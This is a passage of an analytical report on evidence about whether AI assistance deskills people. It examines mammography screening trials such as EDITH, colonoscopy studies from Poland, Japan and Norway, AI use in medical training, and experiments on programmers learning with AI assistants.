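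When cancer is rare, readers may stop searching sooner, because looking longer has almost never turned anything up. They may also demand stronger evidence before recalling a woman, which is often sensible. Suppose a faint shadow multiplies the odds of cancer by ten. In a programme with 5 cancers per 1,000 women, a woman with that shadow has about a 5 per cent chance of cancer. With 14.6 per 1,000, her chance is about 13 per cent, and a reader could reasonably recall her on the same evidence.

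Readers should therefore find more of the cancers in the sorted mammograms, perhaps the 82.5 per cent that the programme needs. They would probably also recall a higher share of the healthy women whose mammograms they read, as the radiologists in Al-Bazzaz's experiment did. The total number of false alarms could still fall, because nobody would recall the 20,000 women whose examinations the AI had removed.

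The size of the effect is hard to predict. In the hospital experiment, cancer went from rare to half of all cases, whereas sorting would raise it only from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent. The AI also changes which healthy women remain. If its score already accounts for a shadow, a reader who counts that shadow again as independent evidence will overestimate the chance of cancer.

In a MASAI-style arrangement, mammograms with the top score contain many cancers, which should make both readers more alert. Low-scoring mammograms contain even fewer cancers than before, and Wolfe's findings suggest that this rarity alone will lead the lone reader to miss a larger share of them, even if the reader ignores the AI's marks. A programme could reduce this effect by mixing high- and low-scoring mammograms in one session and hiding the scores, but readers could then no longer use the scores as a guide.

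### The English EDITH trial

A still larger trial, Early Detection using Information Technology in Health (EDITH), began recruiting in England in November 2026. It has a budget of £10 million and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Fiona Gilbert, who ran the CADET II trial of CAD, leads EDITH with Sian Taylor-Phillips of the University of Warwick. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial in *Real potential but not a quick fix*, but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

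The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), sets out the design. About 30 screening centres will take part, each using one AI product chosen at random. Every centre will use all three ways of reading, with chance deciding which one applies to each clinic day:

- **Standard reading:** two people read each mammogram without AI.
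- **AI as second reader:** one person reads the mammogram, then the AI looks for cancers that the person might have missed.
- **AI triage:** the AI rates the mammogram first, and readers know its rating. One person reads those with a low likelihood of cancer and two read those with a high likelihood. Those with a very high likelihood always go to arbitration.

The main outcomes are the cancer detection and recall rates. The researchers will treat one extra cancer per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain, a figure they took from MASAI, and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. They will count interval cancers over three years.

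EDITH will measure readers' performance, but neither its registry entry nor the University of Warwick's *Information for the public* mentions testing readers without AI before and after the trial to see whether their unaided skill changes. The registry entry lists "reader behaviour and performance" as a secondary outcome, which the team will examine by AI product, AI threshold, length of reading session, time on task, experience and reading volume. This could show, for example, whether more experienced readers work better with AI. *Information for the public* adds that the team will look at how the screening workforce feels about AI.

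The trial's design could nevertheless provide much of the missing evidence. Readers at each centre will presumably read mammograms from some clinic days with AI and from others without it. If AI erodes their skill, their results under standard reading should get worse as the trial goes on. About 220,000 women will have standard reading, and at the current English detection rate of 9 per 1,000, readers should find about 2,000 cancers among them. That could be enough to reveal a fall in detection of about 9 per cent or more between the first and second halves of the trial. The San Francisco practice's records from the CAD era could reveal only falls of about 15 per cent or more. The researchers would also need comparison figures from centres outside the trial.

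When AI acts as second reader, the first reader decides without its help, so these decisions are another record of unaided performance. They have the same weakness as the first looks in the CAD studies, because the reader knows the software will check the mammogram afterwards.

The same readers would serve all three groups, so if their skills eroded, the AI could also look better than it is. If readers found 3 per cent fewer cancers under standard reading, the control group's detection rate would fall from 9.0 to about 8.7 per 1,000. That alone would give the AI groups an apparent gain of almost 0.3 cancers per 1,000, more than a quarter of the difference the researchers consider meaningful.

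## Colonoscopy in Poland before and after AI

Researchers in Poland compared doctors' unaided colonoscopies from before and after they started working with AI, a comparison that is missing for mammogram readers. Their result is the best-known evidence that working with AI lowers unaided skill.

### The examination and its software

An endoscopist passes a camera on a flexible tube to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining on a screen. The aim is to find and remove polyps, especially adenomas, which can become cancer. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a single colonoscopy misses about 26 per cent of adenomas. Some of the missed adenomas never come into the camera's view, and others appear on the screen but the endoscopist doesn't recognise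 them.

The usual measure of endoscopists' work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards. Guidelines have long set a minimum of 25 per cent, and the American target is now 35 per cent, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025).

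The detection rate is not a sensitivity, because nobody knows how many of the patients had adenomas. It is the product of two quantities:

detection rate = *p* · *u*

Here *p* is the share of patients who have an adenoma, and *u* is the endoscopist's chance of finding at least one in such a patient. A fall in either can lower the rate. If *p* is 0.38 and *u* is 0.75, the rate is about 28 per cent. It drops to about 22 per cent if *u* alone falls to 0.59 or *p* alone falls to 0.30.

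Detection software analyses the video as the endoscopist works, draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, and sometimes plays a sound. Unlike a mammogram reader, the endoscopist controls which images the software receives, so it cannot mark a polyp hidden behind a fold. False alerts are common, though most last only a moment. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the detection rate was 44.7 per cent with the software and 36.7 per cent without it.

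### Four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that introduced such software between 25 November and 14 December 2021. The centres then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the software arrived, to give the endoscopists time to get used to it. The same 19 endoscopists worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

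The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, endoscopists would have found an adenoma in about one more patient in every 17. Adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were about a third lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.89).

The fall varied greatly between centres. The later figures here come from subtracting each centre's earlier results from its totals.

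| Centre | Before AI | Afterwards, without AI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |
| All | 226 of 795 (28.4%) | 145 of 648 (22.4%) | −6.0 |

Budzyń and colleagues call their study observational. People sometimes describe it as a randomised trial, understandably, because the four centres were taking part in one, called ACCEPT, which used the date to decide which patients had AI. But that random assignment only supports a comparison between days with and without AI in the later period. The fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent is a difference between two periods, and patients were not randomly assigned to those periods.

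Zhou notes that it is unclear whether all the later patients without AI were assigned at random. ACCEPT enrolled people who came for screening, whereas this study covers patients whose doctors had referred them, for example because of symptoms or earlier polyps. Whether these patients had AI depended on whether the machine was on that day.

The Healthcare in Europe headline *Using AI support makes endoscopists lose skills, study finds* made a causal claim. A subheading in Lenharo's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) likewise stated that reliance on AI "degrades the abilities of physicians and software engineers". The study's researchers were more careful in their reply to letters from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and others, describing the work as a source of hypotheses and calling for studies to determine "whether this effect is genuine".

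### The days with AI

In the later period, endoscopists found adenomas in 186 of the 734 patients they examined with AI, or 25.3 per cent. This rate was 2.9 percentage points higher than on days without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It was still below the 28.4 per cent that the same endoscopists had achieved before they had AI.

In a randomised trial that Budzyń and colleagues cite, the same software raised detection by about 20 per cent in relative terms. If neither the patients nor the endoscopists had changed, the rate with AI should have been higher, at about 34 per cent. So whatever lowered detection in the later period seems to have done so both with and without the software. A change in the patients would have that effect, as would a loss of skill that the software did not make up for, but a lapse that occurred only when the software was off would not. The argument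 is weaker if the software did little in these clinics, just as another system produced no gain in a three-month trial at Zhou's own hospital.

The same figures led Budzyń and colleagues to suspect that randomised trials of colonoscopy exaggerate AI's benefit because endoscopists in the unaided groups have lost skill, as could also happen in screening trials. Zhou replied that this depends on whether the endoscopists in each trial's unaided group had also been using AI.

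An American study avoids the problem because its comparison sites did not have the software, so AI could not have deskilled their endoscopists and inflated the gain. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that the Veterans Health Administration installed the software in 42 randomly chosen facilities and compared them with 97 others. The detection rate rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at facilities with the software and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent at the others, a net gain of about five points. The gain in the pooled trials was eight points. The trials may have exaggerated the benefit somewhat, as Budzyń and colleagues suspected, but routine use often produces smaller gains than trials for other reasons.

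### Different patients, a different winter

The patients in the later period were somewhat younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and 45 per cent were men instead of 38 per cent. Adenomas are more common in older people and in men, so the age difference would lower the detection rate and the sex difference would raise it, but neither is large enough to matter much. Endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8 per cent of younger ones. The share of older patients would therefore have to drop by 29 percentage points to lower the overall rate by six points, far more than a three-year change in the median age implies. Adjusting for age, sex and alarm symptoms hardly changed the odds ratio from its unadjusted value of 0.70.

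A bigger gap is the reason for each examination, which was unknown for 35 per cent of the earlier patients and 40 per cent of the later ones. The statistical model distinguished only between patients with alarm symptoms, such as bleeding or weight loss, and everyone else. It therefore grouped patients returning after earlier polyps, who are quite likely to have more, with patients who had a change in bowel habits.

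The mix of patients may have changed because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 for most of the year. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible confounder. People who had waited longer or had less urgent complaints may have had fewer adenomas. Some people who would have come for screening may also have obtained a referral instead.

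Diagnostic examinations were replacing screening ones, so the near doubling does not show that the endoscopists' workload doubled. They may still have been busier and withdrawn the colonoscope faster, which would lower detection with or without AI. The study has no record of withdrawal times, so there is no way to check whether they did.

The effect of season is harder to assess. The first period ran from September to early December and the second through the winter to 9 March. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation among the possible explanations of the fall in detection. Detection at the American comparison sites changed by less than a point, but that is an average over 97 facilities and more than 200,000 colonoscopies. Four centres can vary far more over a few months. The study has no results from similar Polish centres that had not introduced AI, which would have shown how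 much of the six-point fall was due to the season or the suspension.

Two of the study's other results could in principle help show whether detection fell because patients were healthier or because endoscopists searched less well. Colonoscopies found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per procedure in both periods. If later patients had simply been healthier, that number should probably have fallen too, which suggests that endoscopists were missing small adenomas. On the other hand, patients with at least one adenoma had 1.9 on average in both periods, and poorer searching should have lowered that figure a little. Both comparisons are too imprecise to settle the question. Even a fall of a fifth in advanced adenomas would be well within the margin of error.

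### A few endoscopists and one centre

The researchers included only endoscopists who had worked in both periods, so new staff cannot explain the fall. Most of the 19 did worse in the second period, and four did better. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4. The women did about a quarter of the later colonoscopies but account for about two thirds of the shortfall in detections. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more, and the pattern may have more to do with where these five worked or which patients they saw.

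Centre 3 has a similar influence on the result. Without it, the detection rate at the other three falls from 24.7 to 20.2 per cent, and a simple margin of error for that fall no longer excludes zero. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the large falls at the two centres with high starting rates may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why rates at these two fell more than at the others, but it would explain the fall in the average of all four only if detection rates happened to be unusually high overall in autumn 2021.

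The published confidence interval is probably also too narrow. The test behind it treats the colonoscopies as independent. The adjusted model allows endoscopists to start from different levels but assumes that AI changed the odds by the same factor for all of them, although the results suggest that the effect varied. With this much variation among 19 people at four centres, a different 19 could have produced a noticeably different average.

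### Attention or skill

If AI did cause some of the fall, that would count as deskilling. It could be a habit that disappears within days of permanently switching the software off, or a loss of ability that takes months of practice to repair.

The endoscopists are unlikely to have lost skill through lack of practice. By 9 March 2022, no centre had used the software for more than 15 weeks. The endoscopists had nearly three decades of experience, and in the later study period they each did an average of about 39 diagnostic colonoscopies with the software and 34 without it.

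A change in effort is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite as evidence an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on. In a letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov interpreted the same experiment as a sign that endoscopists wait for the software's cues instead of searching systematically. But the participants were watching recorded video, and their eye movements changed while the AI was on. This change could explain the Polish result only if it carried over to colonoscopies done without AI.

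Van de Sande and colleagues offered a milder interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When software reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to others. An endoscopist might watch less closely for polyps but take more care to expose the whole lining. They consider this harmless unless institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the software is absent or wrong. But the Polish data contain no sign of a compensating gain. The detection rate would have risen if exposing more of the lining had outweighed the endoscopists' weaker vigilance.

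Timing could help distinguish these explanations. A habit of waiting for cues should be strongest on the first day after a run of days with AI, while a gradual loss of skill should be larger in March than in December. The study is too small to test either prediction. If its 648 later colonoscopies were split in half, the detection rates of the two halves could differ by about six percentage points by chance.

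Levartovsky and Kopylov also pointed to sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are hard to see and can become cancer. The Polish detection rate doesn't include them. In their reply, Budzyń's team agreed that any loss might be greater for these lesions because finding them takes more mental effort, but nobody has tested this.

### Three years in a Japanese hospital

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion. From January 2021 to December 2023, a hospital in Yokohama had detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers matched patients in the two groups on age, sex, reason for the examination and quality of bowel preparation, which left 2,356 in each group. Fifty-three endoscopists did the examinations, according to *Author commentary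 on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

Misawa, Kudo and colleagues (2025) reported at a conference, in *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection*, that endoscopists found adenomas in 40.5 per cent of patients with AI and 32.4 per cent without it. They tracked unaided skill with a cumulative sum, a running score that improves when the endoscopist finds an adenoma in a colonoscopy and worsens when they find none. The steps are sized so that the score stays level if the endoscopist finds adenomas at a chosen target rate. Endoscopists whose detection rate before AI was at least 25 per cent improved in their unaided work, while those with lower rates showed no significant change.

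The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) called the Japanese study the first robust evidence that long-term AI use does not deskill endoscopists. It contrasted the result with the Polish one, which it mistakenly said was strongest among less experienced endoscopists. All 19 Polish endoscopists were highly experienced. The editorial also acknowledged that the Japanese study took place at a single hospital, included no beginners and had developers of the software on its team.

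The two results conflict less than they seem to. The Polish fall happened within about three months of the software's arrival. If the Yokohama endoscopists' unaided detection had dropped a few points in their first weeks with AI and then stayed there, it would not have declined over the following three years. A cumulative sum can also miss a moderate loss. With a target of 25 per cent, an endoscopist who dropped from 40 to 34 per cent would still be above the target, so their score would keep improving.

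The endoscopists could also have improved over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. All of them used AI for some patients, so there was no comparison group to show how much they would have improved without it. The strongest evidence against deskilling is that the high detectors improved, even though regression to the mean alone should have lowered their later results a little. The same effect should have raised the low detectors' results, so their flat results could hide a small loss of skill.

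In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) also noted that endoscopists in the Japanese data had found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it. They suggested that the software distracts endoscopists with trivial polyps. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Yokohama team answered that the numbers were small and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the matching had missed. The cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across, so endoscopists were unlikely to have overlooked many of them.

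The reply is convincing about the cancers. But if matching left one group with twice as many cancers as the other, the groups may differ in other respects too, and the comparison between them is less reliable than it looked. The reply's figures are also inconsistent. It gives 31 cancers without AI, which is 1.3 per cent of 2,356 patients, but reports the share as 1.8 per cent.

### After the software was switched off

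The most direct test of a lasting loss comes from Norway. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study and the Japanese conference report, so the conflicting results do not come from rival research groups.

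| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). This interval is compatible with a fall of up to about five percentage points, but not with a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. Three of the six did better than before and three did worse.

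For the inexperienced group, the apparent gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which endoscopist did each examination (odds ratio 1.03, 0.79 to 1.34). The three endoscopists with the lowest starting rates each did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate. The group's last-phase colonoscopies took place on average 17 months after those in the first phase. These endoscopists should have improved with practice over that time, which could have masked a loss.

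Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a difference in timing might reconcile their result with the Polish one. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped. If expecting to have AI again soon changes how hard people search, the effect could fade after the software is removed. This fits with the short exposure in Poland, but no one has observed such a recovery. The Norwegian endoscopists did not work unaided during the period when they used AI, so it is unknown whether their unaided performance ever declined.

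Two other differences could explain the contrast even if there was no recovery. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, and there are hints in the Polish figures that any extra adenomas missed were mainly small. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may have paid it little attention, which would have given it little chance to change how they worked.

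Interviews with 13 Canadian endoscopists support that possibility. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) found that endoscopists early in their careers relied on the software most, while most of those late in their careers found the alerts distracting and stopped using it. If the same is true in Poland, the 19 endoscopists there were the kind least likely to become dependent on AI. However, they had less choice about using it than the Canadians, because their centres' machines switched it on automatically.

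Orzeszko and colleagues compared three endoscopists who had used AI from the start of their training with three who had trained without it, each over the first 1,000 colonoscopies after training, all done unaided. The detection rate was 35.5 per cent for those trained with AI and 30.3 per cent for the others. This is the opposite of what never-skilling would predict, but the comparison is between only six people. If endoscopists' true detection rates typically differ from the average by five points, two groups of three will often differ by four points or more, even if training with AI has no effect.

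### Whether the Polish loss has lasted

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the Polish comparison with a control group, or followed the same endoscopists through unaided work before AI, during its use and after its removal. Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomised crossover trials, where endoscopists work both with and without AI, in random order. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, researchers would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each of two groups. Detecting a fall half as large would take about 3,400 in each. Allowing for differences between endoscopists would raise both figures.

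Existing records might provide an answer sooner. ACCEPT was still running in early 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (2026), and Poland's suspension of screening lasted until December 2022. If the four centres kept alternating between days with and without AI, researchers could compare unaided colonoscopies from autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, matching the season and with the screening programme running in both periods. If the detection rate had returned to nearly 28 per cent, that would suggest that the first winter's fall came from the patients or a temporary lapse. If it was still near 22 per cent, a lasting effect of AI would be considerably more likely.

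## Trainees and programmers who learn their work with AI

The Polish endoscopists learned their work long before they had AI. Someone who trains with AI from the start has no earlier level of skill to lose, so never-skilling, the failure to develop a skill in the first place, would be visible only if their cohort were less able than earlier ones. Radiologists who took part in *From resistance to reliance* feared that residents with constant AI support would not develop diagnostic intuition, but most saw this as a future danger rather than something they had already observed.

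*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a related risk called mis-skilling, in which people learn something false from an AI's errors. A trainee whose software regularly misses one kind of cancer may learn to see that cancer as normal, and would then struggle to catch the software's mistakes.

### Residents reading with the AI switched on

Most studies measure how well trainees perform with AI, not what they learn from it. In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) asked eight radiology residents in Brescia to score the lung damage on chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients from 0 to 18. Each resident scored 50 images without AI, 50 with an AI score they could choose to see, and 50 with the AI score on screen from the start. When they had the choice, they consulted the AI for 70 per cent of the images. With AI, they made smaller errors and agreed more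 with one another.

Savardi and colleagues also looked at what happened when the AI was wrong. Five expert radiologists had agreed that an error of up to two points was acceptable. As the AI's error rose from two points to three, the residents' errors grew at about the same rate. Beyond three points they mostly stopped following it, and their average error levelled off at a little under three. The researchers called this resilience, but an average error of nearly three points still exceeds the two points the experts had accepted. The residents may have noticed only the AI's worst errors, or these X-rays may have been hard for everyone. The second possibility can't be checked because the residents did not score the same images unaided.

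Despite its title, the study did not test whether the residents gained or lost skill, because it did not compare their unaided scoring before and after they used the AI. Studies of residents reading mammograms have the same gap. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a Singapore study, residents improved more with AI than other radiologists did, and senior residents using it came close to the consultants' accuracy. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* states that it was not designed to evaluate training. No published trial appears to have trained residents to read mammograms with AI and then tested them without it.

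### Trials that removed the AI before the test

Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*, gave 79 Saudi students a one-hour lesson on judging the depth of tooth decay from X-rays. About half saw each X-ray both plain and with an AI's coloured markings, while the rest saw only the plain version. A day later, each student judged 60 tooth surfaces without AI. Those taught with AI got 27.7 right on average, and the others 27.4.

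This result is weak evidence that AI does no harm, because neither group learned much. Four weeks before the lesson, the two groups had scored 30.0 and 28.8 on a similar test. The AI group was already faster before the lesson, and both groups cut their time by about four minutes, although the researchers credited the AI with making students faster.

Fu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-view AI output variability as a teaching resource*, used an AI's inconsistency to teach residents. The software rated ultrasound images of thyroid nodules one at a time, so two views of the same nodule could get different ratings. In a 90-minute session, a teacher showed 26 residents these disagreements and had them work out the likely cause, choose the most representative view and defend their own rating. Another 26 residents discussed the same cases with the same teacher, but without the AI's ratings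 or the prompts to compare views.

| Nodules rated correctly without AI, out of 20 | Before | Straight after | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught with the AI's disagreements | 11.6 | 14.2 | 12.5 |
| Ordinary teaching | 11.5 | 12.5 | 11.7 |

The difference was clear straight after the session but no longer statistically significant after four weeks. The gain may also have come from the prompts to compare views, which a teacher could give without AI.

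Other trials have had mixed results. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who trained with computer-aided diagnosis averaged 52 out of 100 afterwards, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. The review also reports an 18-month trial in which residents with AI-assisted training diagnosed thyroid nodules more accurately than those with conventional training. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* compares two trials with medical students. AI training with 100 practice cases helped students recognise hip fractures, but training with only 15 cases made no significant difference to how well they read chest X-rays.

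In these trials, AI was part of a course designed to teach. The results show that people can learn from AI, at least in the short term, but not what happens to residents who spend years doing ordinary work with an AI that marks each image before they look at it.

### Whether the trainee or the AI answers first

The timing of the AI's markings affects what residents learn. A resident who commits to an answer before seeing the markings finds out which cancers they overlooked. A resident who sees them from the start may agree with every one and never know which cancers they would have missed alone.

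The best evidence on this distinction comes from school mathematics. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial by Hamsa Bastani's team in which high school students who practised with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed to act as a tutor reduced the harm. *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training* reports that first-year residents did better on an exam after studying with a chatbot, and best when a teacher also discussed the material with them.

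AI feedback could be especially valuable in breast screening, where a reader may otherwise wait years to learn of a missed cancer. But it can only teach what the AI gets right. If a trainee overlooks a cancer that the AI also missed, the feedback will confirm the mistake. Teaching trainees to spot these cancers requires cases whose outcomes are known from biopsies or later diagnoses.

The best order may also change as a trainee progresses. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps a beginner becomes unnecessary or even disruptive once the learner has their own framework. AI markings might therefore help a resident in the first weeks but hinder them a year later.

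### Learning a new programming library

Programmers get much faster feedback than mammogram readers, because faulty code often fails as soon as they run it. They also increasingly supervise AI that writes code for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether using AI to complete a task prevents programmers from learning the skills they would need to check the AI's work. Tamkin works at the AI company Anthropic, and Shen did the research through its fellowship programme.

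The study included 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. In the first, they wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. In the second, they retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone could search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI.

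The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, about 15 per cent of the available marks (the paper gives 17 per cent). With only 52 participants, the true gap could be anywhere from about one point to seven. The AI group was not significantly faster, but all 26 of its members finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing faults in code) and smallest on questions about reading code. Programmers without AI got more practice at debugging because they typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Fixing some of those errors required understanding how Trio works. Shen and Tamkin think solving these problems independently helped people learn.

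They watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
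| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three groups averaged about 69 per cent, close to the roughly 66 per cent for programmers without AI. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made little difference. But people were not randomly assigned to these ways of working. Those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio, and might have scored well anyway.

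The participants were new to Trio but not to programming. Anthropic describes them as "mostly junior" in its summary of the study, yet more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The experiment therefore shows how AI affects experienced people learning a new tool. Beginners who have never debugged anything without AI might lose more, because they would also lack the general skills these programmers already had.

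A quiz also differs from reviewing code at work, where a programmer can consult the documentation, run tests and ask an AI for help. Someone who scored badly might still catch a fault with these resources, or might not realise there was anything to look for. Shen and Tamkin expect newer tools that do more of the work by themselves to reduce learning further. The low scores of people who delegated everything make this plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

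### Giving up after the AI is gone

Liu and colleagues tested much larger groups on simpler tasks. In three experiments with 1,222 people, some solved problems with a GPT-5 assistant and others without it. The assistant already had the solutions, so people could ask it for the answer. After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems. People could skip a problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

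| Final problems | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3, reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment's estimate of the harm is too high. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass that test by getting answers from the AI. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people on problems that everyone had to attempt without AI, and the gap between the groups in solving problems shrank from 17 points to six. That gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping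 problems was not.

Some of the loss seems to come from reduced effort. In the second experiment, the gap falls from six points to about four when only attempted problems are counted. Similarly, the Polish endoscopists may have lost skill or just tried less hard without AI. Although mammogram readers cannot skip a case, they can search it less thoroughly.

In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent, about the same as the 77 per cent in the group without AI. People who had the AI but chose not to use it solved 89 per cent. Neither they nor the group without AI had used it, so most of the 12-point gap between them probably reflects who chose to do without it. The same kind of selection could explain some of the difference between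 people who asked for hints and those who asked for answers, and between Shen and Tamkin's six groups.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, and they asked more often when help was easier to get.

These experiments show that people learn less from problems an AI has solved for them, which is one way never-skilling could occur. But they tested people immediately after only minutes of AI use, so they do not show whether the loss would grow over years or disappear after a few hours of practice.

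*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers on the practice and contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Those whose practice looked more like AI use improved more slowly, except for users linked to the teams in two elite competitions. Among newer programmers who reached one of these competitions, a stronger shift towards AI-like practice was associated with better performance without AI. The researchers suggest that the competitions select people who use AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it. But the study is observational, and people who were already struggling or losing interest may have turned to AI more.

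### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

Programmers who use AI every day have noticed the problem themselves. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they used Claude, the company's AI, in 59 per cent of their work. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work to Claude, so most of what it produced still needed some supervision.

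Some employees worried about what the report calls the "paradox of supervision". Supervising Claude takes coding skills that people may lose by relying on it. One said they worried "much more about the oversight and supervision problem" than about being unable to code independently. Others missed what they used to learn by accident. An engineer who tracks down a fault by hand reads code and documentation that turns out to be irrelevant and learns how the system works along the way, but Claude often goes straight to the fault. Debugging was the most common daily use of Claude, at 55 per cent of staff, and was also the skill in which Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap.

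The concern was greater for junior staff. One senior engineer said they could judge Claude's output because they had spent years coding "the hard way", and thought that someone earlier in their career would need to make a deliberate effort to keep improving. Bainbridge had made much the same point about the first supervisors of automated plants. Another senior engineer said that junior colleagues came to them with questions less often, but got better answers from Claude and learned faster.

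Other employees were not worried. One admitted to losing skills but expected to recover them if necessary. Another thought they had learned faster because they could test ideas quickly, and a third doubted that programmers would ever again need to work without AI. Some did tasks by hand to stay in practice.

The survey recorded what the staff believed and did not measure whether their skills had changed. Their responses were not anonymous, their employer makes the product, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to take part. The staff were also unusually early and heavy users, and much more capable models have since replaced the ones they used.

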